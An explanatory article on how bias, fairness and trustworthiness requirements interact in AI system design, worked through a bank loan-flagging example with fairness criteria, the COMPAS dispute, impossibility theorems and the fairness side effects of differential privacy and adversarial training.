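# Combining bias, fairness and trustworthiness requirements in one AI system design

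## What bias, fairness and trustworthiness mean, and what a design has to combine

Bias, fairness and trustworthiness are related concerns in the design of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Bias is a systematic error or skew in data, in a model or in human judgment. Fairness concerns how a system treats people and groups, and people disagree about what it requires. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system merits reliance. Researchers developed separate measures and remedies for each, but an organisation needs its system to meet all three sets of requirements at once, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Combining the requirements is a task for systems engineering, the discipline of designing a whole system, including its people and procedures, from stated needs through to operation.

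### One loan system, three questions

In a variant of the mortgage example from the textbook chapter *Fairness*, a bank uses a machine-learning model to flag loan applications for review. The model was trained on records of the bank's past loans. It scores each new application for the risk that the applicant will not repay, and an employee reviews applications that score above a set threshold.

The bank's lending records may contain bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias from random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Random errors balance out on average, whereas bias keeps distorting the result however much data the bank collects. If the records contain employees' own risk ratings, the model learns the employees' prejudices along with their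 expertise. If the records include few applicants from a minority, the model predicts less well for that minority. The system can also spoil its own data. When reviewers turn down most flagged applicants, the bank never learns which of them would have repaid, and the next model trains on what is left. Deleting a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which a system should not wrongly treat people differently) does not help much, because a model can often infer ethnic origin from an address.

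A bias is not necessarily unfair. If the bank's software records every application as arriving an hour late, the data contains a systematic error, but no applicant is worse off. A model can also be criticised as unfair when it makes no statistical error. American banks have a documented history of redlining, which means refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods or charging more there, and *Fairness* cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in 2019 white families held on average 7.8 times the wealth of Black families. A model could measure the resulting difference in repayment risk accurately, and a critic could still object that the bank is passing the effects of old discrimination on to new applicants. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias measure deviation from profit maximisation by the decision-maker, so a lender that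 maximises profit perfectly counts as unbiased regardless of the effect on applicants.

*Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) includes discriminatory and unjust outcomes in the meaning of "bias", which is close to ordinary speech. For engineering, the narrower sense of a skew from a reference value is more useful, because engineers can establish a skew with data, while calling it unfair requires a moral or legal argument.

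Even if the bank corrected its records and everyone accepted how it treats different groups, people might still be wrong to rely on the system. Applicants might be able to escape a flag by rewording one field, which is a failure of robustness. An outsider might be able to work out from the model's outputs whose records the bank used for training, which is a failure of privacy. Reviewers might be unable to find out what triggered a flag, which is a failure of explainability. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) divides trustworthy AI into robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Official frameworks have longer lists, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that definitions vary across communities and fields of application. Schwartz and colleagues add a simpler test, which is whether the system does what its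 makers claim.

All this concerns whether the system deserves trust, which users may misjudge. The *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024), from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) in the United States, treats trust as a property of the relationship between user and system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. For example, a loan officer can trust a bad model or ignore a good one, and either mistake changes how the officer and model work together.

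Fairness is one part of trustworthiness, and bias is one of several causes of unfairness. Bias can also damage trustworthiness without causing unfairness, for instance when a model trained on data from boom years underestimates everyone's risk in a recession.

### Counting the errors

Most statistical measures of fairness start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by what the system predicted and what was true. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 loan applications. The system tries to predict failure to repay, and a "positive" is an application that it flags.

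| | Would not repay | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the property, here 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. The true positive rate is the share of those people whom the system flags, here 160 of 200, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags, here 80 of 800, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the property, here 160 of 240, or about 67 percent.

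The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, since both count the same 80 people. The false positive rate divides them by everyone who would repay, which gives 10 percent, while the share of wrong flags divides them by everyone with a flag, which gives 33 percent. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the second formula but calls it the false positive rate. Sources also differ on what "positive" means. In *Fairness* it means a granted loan, so a false positive is a loan that goes bad.

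An auditor assesses fairness by filling in the matrix separately for each group and comparing the results. A fairness criterion is a testable condition that either this comparison or the treatment of individuals must meet. F = 1 means an applicant is flagged, Y = 1 means the applicant would not repay, and A is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of every group, so that P(F = 1 | A) does not depend on A.
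- Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group, so that P(F = 1 | Y, A) does not depend on A.
- Equal precision, also known as predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often in every group, so that P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) does not depend on A.
- Individual fairness requires similar treatment for any two applicants who are similar in the respects that matter to the decision.

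Individual fairness rests on the principle of treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that this principle cannot settle the choice among the other criteria, because its implications depend on what "alike" means. It supports equalized odds if "alike" means equally likely to default, and equal precision if it means having the same score. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy both criteria, so someone has to choose between them.

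The rates are also only estimates. In a group with 40 applicants who would repay, one extra wrong flag raises the false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. For this reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the common practice of comparing a single number with a fixed limit. This practice produces false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

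### Remedies and what they hold constant

A mitigation is a change to data, training, outputs or procedure that aims to reduce one kind of harm. Three techniques recur in work on combining requirements. Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others, so that a group with few or skewed records counts for more when the model learns. Adversarial training shows the model inputs altered to fool it, along with the right answers, so that it learns to resist such alterations. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that the result of training barely depends on whether any one person's record was in the data. Its basic form guarantees that if two datasets differ by one person's record, the probability of any given result differs by at most a factor of e^ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

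*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) compares the goals behind these techniques by what can change without affecting the model's behaviour if the goal is met. For fairness, this is the protected attribute. For privacy, it is the presence of one individual in the training data, and for robustness, it is the environment, such as the state of the economy. Explainability fits less neatly, because the output should respond to some changes and not to others, in a way that people can follow. A test for one goal therefore cannot replace a test for another. For example, if an auditor swaps the ethnic origin on an application and the score stays the same, that does not show how the model would behave in a recession.

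### From model to system

So far the loan example has mostly concerned the model, the learned function that turns an application into a score. The system is everything that takes part in the decision, including the model, the application form, the database, the threshold, the screen that shows the flag, the employee who reads it and the procedure for appeals. With the same confusion matrix, a model's errors can cause a nuisance or serious harm, depending on whether a flag leads to a phone call or an automatic refusal.

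*Fairness* holds that almost all hard fairness problems are system-wide and that work on the model alone cannot resolve them. In one of its examples, an online tutoring product used a model that sometimes made mistakes in detecting cheating, so the designers made the product offer extra exercises instead of an accusation. This limited the damage from any error, biased or not. In another, researchers saw police officers act on the crime predictions that matched their own prejudices and ignore the rest, which a perfectly fair model would not have prevented. SERC accordingly distinguishes three levels of analysis (the algorithm, the AI-enabled system, and the people and technologies working together) and considers the last the least understood.

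Systems engineering provides an order for the whole design process, which the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) sets out as a series of technical processes in the fifth edition of its handbook. The work begins with the needs of the people the system affects. The bank wants to catch risky loans before it pays out, and applicants want a quick answer and no groundless suspicion. Engineers turn these needs into requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must do or what properties it must have. One requirement might be that the false positive rates of any two large groups differ by no more than two percentage points over a year.

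Next comes the architecture, which divides the system into parts and fixes how they connect. For the loan system this includes an awkward decision about which part may see applicants' ethnic origin, because the bank cannot compare groups without it and does not want the model to use it. Detailed design, implementation and integration follow, and then two kinds of checking that outsiders often run together. Verification asks whether the engineers built the system to specification. Validation asks whether the system meets the need in the setting where people will use it. In the words of NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". (Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" for something narrower, the tuning of a model on data held back from training.)

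A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the gap in false positive rates is one percentage point, well within the requirement, but each review takes six weeks and wrongly flagged applicants lose the houses they hoped to buy. The system meets its specification, but the specification left out the applicants' need for a quick review. NASA advises validating in every phase of development, using models and prototypes, because corrections cost less early on. Once the system is in operation, the bank has to keep measuring because the applicants, the economy and the reviewers' habits all change.

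### Why the lines of work grew apart

Part of the explanation is social, as researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety, which includes robustness as well as long-term catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which includes fairness, accountability and transparency. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and only 9.5 percent of the papers matched keywords from both. Researchers' interests seem to cross between the fields more than their collaborations do, since by the same keyword count 51 percent of those with at least two papers had touched on both.

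The communities also started from different problems. The current literature on algorithmic fairness grew rapidly from 2016, following a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It draws on law and philosophy as much as on computer science. Robustness research developed in response to attacks and changing conditions. Engineers had already studied reliability, safety and security for decades, mostly in machines that did not learn their behaviour from data.

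These requirements came to be measured separately and addressed at different stages of development. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) lists a measure for each: accuracy on deliberately altered inputs for robustness to such attacks, the size of ε for privacy, and demographic parity for fairness. Developers can reweight data before training and use adversarial training during it, and a bank can adjust its thresholds afterwards. Each technique typically addresses one risk, and its inventors test it on data and models they choose. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 published techniques and brought 11 of them into a common test framework.

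A company can easily reproduce this division internally. Suppose the bank hands out three checklists. The data team reweights the loan records and ticks off bias. The compliance team measures false positive rates, finds them close enough and ticks off fairness. The security team then retrains the model with differential privacy and adversarial training and ticks off trustworthiness. The deployed model is no longer the one the compliance team measured, and none of the checklists requires a new measurement. The trustworthiness checklist may well include fairness too, and the security team could meet that requirement with demographic parity while the compliance team was using equalized odds. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, warn that simply combining methods that each improve one aspect does not guarantee a more trustworthy system.

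A design therefore has to combine its requirements in one version of one system, with agreed definitions and tests that someone repeats after every change. Engineers call this regression testing. It would show the bank that the security team's retraining had widened the gap in false positive rates. The bank would still have to decide whether to accept the wider gap, weaken the privacy guarantee or redesign the review.

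## Why fairness criteria cannot all be met at once

Suppose the bank's compliance team wants equal error rates across ethnic groups, while its credit team wants flags to be equally precise for every group. In most realistic conditions, no model can meet both requirements exactly. Researchers worked out the arithmetic behind this conflict in response to a public dispute over a different risk score.

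### The COMPAS dispute

Some US courts use COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both described the data correctly, but ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision.

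Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. According to those records, 51 percent of the Black and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova showed that with base rates this far apart, a label that is equally precise for both groups must have different error rates for each.

The conflict between fairness criteria predates COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that a test could not meet all of them at once.

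### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Take a group of N loan applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them would not repay. The system flags a share of these people equal to its true positive rate (TPR), which makes TPR × p × N correct flags. If precision, or positive predictive value, is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N applicants who would repay gives the false positive rate (FPR):

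FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the 1,000 loan applications in the earlier confusion matrix, the base rate was 20 percent, precision was two thirds and the true positive rate was 80 percent. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10 percent, which matches the rate counted from the matrix.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor still depends on the base rate, so the false positive rates must differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent:

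| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An applicant from group A who would repay is four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B. The bank can close this gap only by creating another. If it keeps precision at 80 percent and lowers group A's false positive rate to 5 percent, it can make only 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones in that group, so it misses 400 of the 500 risky loans. If it instead sets a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent for both groups, precision becomes 89 percent in group A and 67 percent in group B.

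The same formula explains most of the COMPAS gap. The base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, which makes the first factor about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. The label was also applied to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Chouldechova calculated that if the label had the same precision (59 percent) and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

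According to the formula, the conflict disappears if both groups have the same base rate. It also disappears if the system never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some people it should have caught, because the middle factor is then zero for both groups.

### A second theorem, for scores

Many systems produce a score before anyone sets a threshold. For such scores, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. First, the score is calibrated within each group, meaning that of the people in the group who receive a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the predicted property. Second, people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups. Third, people who lack the property also receive the same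 average score in both groups.

In a calibrated group of N people with base rate p, the scores add up to pN, the number of people with the property. Let y be the average score of those who have it and x the average score of those who do not. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If two groups have the same x and the same y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rate of default is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and defaulters in both groups have an average score of 0.8, the people who would repay average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The argument holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a human expert's estimates.

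The two theorems are related but cover different fairness criteria. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision between groups once someone sets a threshold, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in each group.

Demographic parity, the requirement to flag the same share of each group, creates further conflicts. The flagged share of a group equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If both error rates are equal across groups but base rates differ, the flagged shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, which makes the flag no better than chance. Demographic parity and equal precision can both be met when base rates differ, but the flag then catches a different share of the risky loans in each group. For example, the bank could flag 200 people in each group with 80 percent precision, and it would catch 32 percent of the risky loans in group A and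 80 percent in group B. The two criteria become incompatible if unflagged applicants must also default at the same rate in both groups, because the overall base rates would then have to be equal.

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of satisfied criteria can certify a model as fair. Whenever the two groups' data differ, some comparison outside the list will show a difference between them, even if their base rates are equal. This is a reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but a limited one, since the comparison that fails could be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about.

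### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on certain combinations of criteria, but one gap can narrow without widening another. If the bank finds better data and raises both precision and the true positive rate from 80 to 90 percent in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 10 and 2.5 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5, while precision and the true positive rate stay equal across the groups.

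A strict tradeoff between two fairness gaps arises in the special case where a system meets equalized odds exactly. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures each gap by mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. In this case, the demographic parity gap and the precision gap (covering flagged and unflagged people) add up to the amount that group membership reveals about the true outcome. That total is fixed, so reducing either gap increases the other by the same amount.

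The theorems do not rule out small gaps on several criteria at once. If two groups have base rates of 30 and 20 percent, and precision and true positive rate are both 80 percent in each group, the false positive rates are 8.6 and 5 percent. A requirement with a five-point tolerance would allow this 3.6-point difference, even though one group's false positive rate is 1.7 times the other's. A requirement therefore has to state whether its tolerance is a difference or a ratio.

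In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how many more solutions such tolerances allow. They divided the possible error rates and precision values into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied the identity for two groups. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations worked, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, 199,314 did. They then tested five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and US census data. For each combination of an outcome and a protected attribute, they searched for a set of people to select that would keep false positive rates, false negative rates and precision close across groups, and they found one in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three failures was a German exam for which the base rates were 27 percent among rural students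 and 9 percent among urban ones. They conclude that a margin of five percent is usually workable when base rates differ by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differ by up to twenty.

These results are encouraging, but they are better evidence of what is mathematically possible than of what a bank could build. The search program knew everyone's true outcome, whereas a real model has to predict it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a separate problem. Their result is also compatible with an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which all three conditions can be nearly satisfied only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. That version leaves open how close is close enough, and a ten-point difference in base rates may count as nearly equal. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes more broadly that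 impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs developers face in practice.

Smola and Smola prove an exact minimum for how far a system must depart from one pair of criteria, equal flagged shares and equal error rates. The gap in flagged shares plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are either group's true and false positive rates. If the bank wants a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 10 percent, and the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, the gaps must total at least 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. If the base rates are ten points apart, the minimum is 7 points. They tested this bound on COMPAS and two sets of US income data. Most settings of three established methods for removing group information from a model's inputs stayed far from the bound, so those methods lost more predictive information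 than necessary. A simpler procedure, which draws a threshold at random from a separate distribution for each group, came close to it. Part of the trade-off that developers observe may therefore come from their choice of method.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may behave differently depending on the consequences of a classification. In their model, an institution first equalises the error rates and then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups behave alike. Base rates, precision and error rates are then all equal across the groups. However, the same decision has different consequences depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that scale with income, which many people accept. A bank would find it much harder to justify penalties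 that differ by ethnic origin. The result is also purely theoretical and applies only where people can choose the behaviour in question, which someone who defaults after losing a job cannot.

### Individuals and overlapping groups

Group criteria compare averages, so a system can satisfy them and still treat similar people differently. Suppose the bank narrows the gap in false positive rates by flagging group B above a predicted risk of 50 percent and group A only above 65 percent. If two applicants each have a predicted risk of 60 percent, the bank then flags the one from group B but not the one from group A. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as a conflict between group fairness and individual fairness, which a single threshold satisfies. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) explains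 that treating individuals consistently can, in turn, preserve a gap between groups. Random thresholds can also lead to different decisions for two identical applicants from the same group.

The severity of the conflict between group and individual fairness depends on what makes two people similar. If the model overstates risk in group A, so that a score of 65 percent there corresponds to the same risk as a score of 50 percent in group B, then treating equal risks alike requires separate thresholds. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) presents the two kinds of fairness as complementary. Its loan example requires similar acceptance rates across groups and consistent treatment of applicants who share the attribute that matters for the loan. A bank can easily meet both requirements if that attribute is equally common in each group, but otherwise has to compromise. *On the (In)Compatibility between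 Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) analyses one such compromise. It starts with the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity. Where these violate individual fairness, it relaxes parity step by step, keeping the error as low as possible at each step, and identifies the range in which individual fairness holds.

Another conflict arises because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose there are 250 applicants in each of four groups: minority women, minority men, majority women and majority men. The bank flags 40 percent of the minority women and majority men, and 10 percent of the other two groups. Its flag rate is 25 percent for women, for men, for the minority and for the majority. An audit that checked sex and ethnic origin separately would find perfect demographic parity, even though the bank flags minority women four times as often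 as minority men. *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses this problem as "fairness gerrymandering", a term from earlier work by Kearns and colleagues.

Improving fairness for one protected attribute can also reduce it for another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 mitigation methods to five datasets, each with two protected attributes such as sex and race. When a method targeted one attribute, fairness for the other declined in 57.5 percent of scenarios on average, and in 88.3 percent in the worst case. The decline was large in 29.1 percent of scenarios on average. No theorem makes this decline inevitable, and in many scenarios it did not occur, but a bank that corrects for sex bias still has to measure fairness by ethnic origin again afterwards.

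Checking every intersection of attributes has limits. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between intersections as between the broader groups, which leaves less room for approximate fairness. The number of groups also grows quickly. Five attributes with two values each produce 32 intersections, so 1,000 applicants would leave about 31 in each. If 25 of those would repay and their actual false positive rate is 10 percent, the measured rate will typically be off by about six percentage points. Groups this small produce false alarms, and a bank that finds no significant gap in one has learned very little about how it treats those applicants. To deal with the false alarms, Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

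### Choosing a criterion

Since the criteria conflict, someone has to decide which matters most, as the city of Amsterdam did for its welfare screening system. The mathematics does not help with this choice, and philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about it.

The argument for calibration and equal precision is that a score or a flag should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that otherwise the person using the score has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that none of the usual statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration. In a simple version of his coin example, with invented numbers, half the people in one room hold coins that land heads 90 percent of the time, and the other half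 hold coins that land heads 10 percent of the time. In a second room the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A predictor who knows every coin's bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. The false positive rate is 10 percent and precision is 90 percent in the first room, compared with 40 and 60 percent in the second. Yet the base rates are equal and the predictor has perfect information about each coin's bias, so it is hard to see how the predictor has wronged anyone.

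A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary in every case, but denies that the coin argument applies to most automated decisions in use today. The argument may fail for lending, for example, because a bank does not know anyone's true probability of default and chooses what information to collect. If it collects poor information about one group, that group's risks will look like the coins in the second room, and its members can fairly blame the bank for the extra errors.

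Supporters of equal error rates focus on the people a system harms by mistake. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a high-risk label brings the maximum sentence and a low-risk label the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the gap between groups in average sentence then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. These defendants have done nothing to justify that gap. On this view, fairness concerns how the court treats people, while precision concerns what a judge should believe about a labelled person. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* adds that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

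The main objection to equalising error rates is that it can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In the example above, the bank could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's from 5 to 20 percent, which would add 120 wrong flags without helping group A. The statistician Sharad Goel makes a general version of this objection in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*. He prefers to treat people similarly when the best available estimates put them at similar risk, though he grants that this does not suit every setting and that calibration alone is little guarantee of equitable decisions.

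Much of this disagreement is easier to handle once the decision is specified. Smola and Smola suggest that the social setting should guide the choice of criterion. In their view, courts may have the most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to select the same share of each group. The choice also depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Wrong flags do the most harm when a flag leads to punishment. When it leads to help, such as extra tutoring, the people the system overlooks have the stronger complaint, and Bell and colleagues recommend comparing false negative rates.

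*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the dilemma arises from analysing each decision in isolation, and proposes a "substantive" approach that also considers the surrounding inequality. Chouldechova's sentencing formula shows why this can help. If the bank responds to a flag with a phone call instead of a refusal, the false positive rates remain unequal but do much less harm. The bank still needs a fairness criterion, because it has to decide whom to call.

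The measured base rates may themselves be biased, which is a problem for all of these positions. The COMPAS records show which defendants the authorities caught, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80 percent of them in one group and 50 percent in the other. The records will show base rates of 40 and 25 percent. A score calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more dangerous, and an auditor using the same records will conclude that the score is accurate. The identity still holds because it is true of any set of labels, but precision and error rates now describe arrests instead of crimes.

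Making the base rates equal does not correct the records either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. Conventional measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when measured with data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

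## How a remedy for one problem changes the others

Developers usually test a mitigation by comparing a model that has it with a model that has none. This shows what the mitigation does alone, but little about what happens when a model has two. Many mitigations change the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so one can undo or distort the effect of another.

### Differential privacy and small groups

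Engineers usually train neural networks with differential privacy using an algorithm called DP-SGD. In each of its many small steps, ordinary training takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the parameters that would most improve the prediction for that record. It then adjusts the parameters according to the average gradient. DP-SGD also shortens ("clips") every gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no single record can change the model much, and adds random noise to the result.

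Clipping and noise both tend to hurt small groups most. A model that has seen few records from a group predicts them poorly, so their gradients are long and lose the most to clipping. Suppose a batch contains 90 majority records with gradients of length 1 and 10 minority records with gradients of length 4. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the minority contributes 40 of the 130 units of total length, or 31 percent. If the algorithm clips every gradient to length 1, the minority contributes only 10 of 100 units, or 10 percent. As *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains, the average gradient then shifts towards the direction that suits the majority. The noise is equally large for every group, so it obscures a small contribution more easily than a large one.

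Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper bound on the error that a small image network makes for each group. The part of the bound that comes from the privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ × γ × F)

Here γ is the group's share of the training data, Λ is a factor that shrinks as clipping becomes more severe, and F is the strength of the group's distinguishing features relative to the noise. Halving a group's share doubles this term if the other two factors stay the same. The term is only part of a bound, so the actual error need not double. In a test on artificial data, though, the gaps between groups did widen as the noise increased. Private training can also reduce accuracy on unusual cases within a class. When Xu and Chen trained a network privately to read handwritten digits, the digits it misread were more often badly written.

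How much a group loses from private training depends on more than its size. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an overrepresented group lost more accuracy because it had longer gradients, which can result from more complex data. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) likewise reports that groups' shares of the data do not fully explain which of them lose most when an image generator is trained privately.

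In medical imaging, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares private and non-private models from five starting points on five datasets, using a score on which 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. For models that started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, strong privacy (ε of at most 1) widened the average gap between the best and worst age bands from 5.0 to 6.2 percent. The gap grew for three of the five starting points, while performance in the worst-served subgroup fell for all five, by between 5.9 and 17.7 percent. The smallest loss was in a model already trained on images from the same domain. Models that started from random parameters had small gaps only because they scored close to guessing in every subgroup, between 46.4 and 54.1 percent.

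Researchers disagree about how much of the damage is avoidable. In a 2023 study, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that it mostly arises when developers reuse training settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for a non-private model. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Choosing settings for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the effect of privacy on only one, the COMPAS data. The results also depended on the measure. On US income data, the accuracy gap widened but the gap in another common performance score did not. The reverse happened on employment data. Tuning the settings is therefore worth trying, but the bank still has to measure the fairness criterion it chose. Tuning also creates a privacy risk, because the chosen settings can reveal something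 about the data.

### Adversarial training and uneven protection

A model that resists small alterations must give the same answer for a record and for everything close to it. Adversarial training does this by moving the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the model flags from the rest, away from the training records. This is easy when risky and safe applicants look very different, but when they look alike, the boundary cannot be far from both. Because training minimises the average error, the model then tends to make more errors on whichever type of applicant has fewer records.

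*GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Benz and colleagues in which accuracy on altered inputs varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes (the categories a model predicts, such as types of object in a picture). This imbalance becomes a fairness problem between people if the poorly protected class is more common in one group. Fairness training can also weaken robustness. In *SoK*, a survey of such side effects, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) cite evidence that fairness constraints move the model's decision boundary closer to the training records, which makes the model easier to fool.

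Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured how adversarial training changes a gap between men and women. They used 45,222 records from the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census data, and trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models. The attack altered six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. Rivas and Frank compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores.

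The table shows their results under the strongest attack, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 | 14.0 |
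| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Neural network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training helped with one fairness problem. In the ordinary logistic model, the attack widened the gap in predicted high earners by 4.9 points, and adversarial training cut this increase to 0.7 points. But it hardly changed the gap that existed before any attack, which went from 19.0 to 18.5 points. On unaltered data, the gap in true positive rates rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points in the logistic model and from 8.0 to 8.7 in the neural network, though these increases are uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was more than four points.

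The limit on average scores roughly halved the first gap but reversed the second, so the models now correctly identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men. In the neural network, the reversed gap was about as large as the original. The reversal arose partly because fewer women than men in the data earn over $50,000, so a model can equalise the predicted shares only by giving women a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate or both. A bank that checked only demographic parity would record an improvement, but one that had chosen equalized odds would find that one violation had replaced another.

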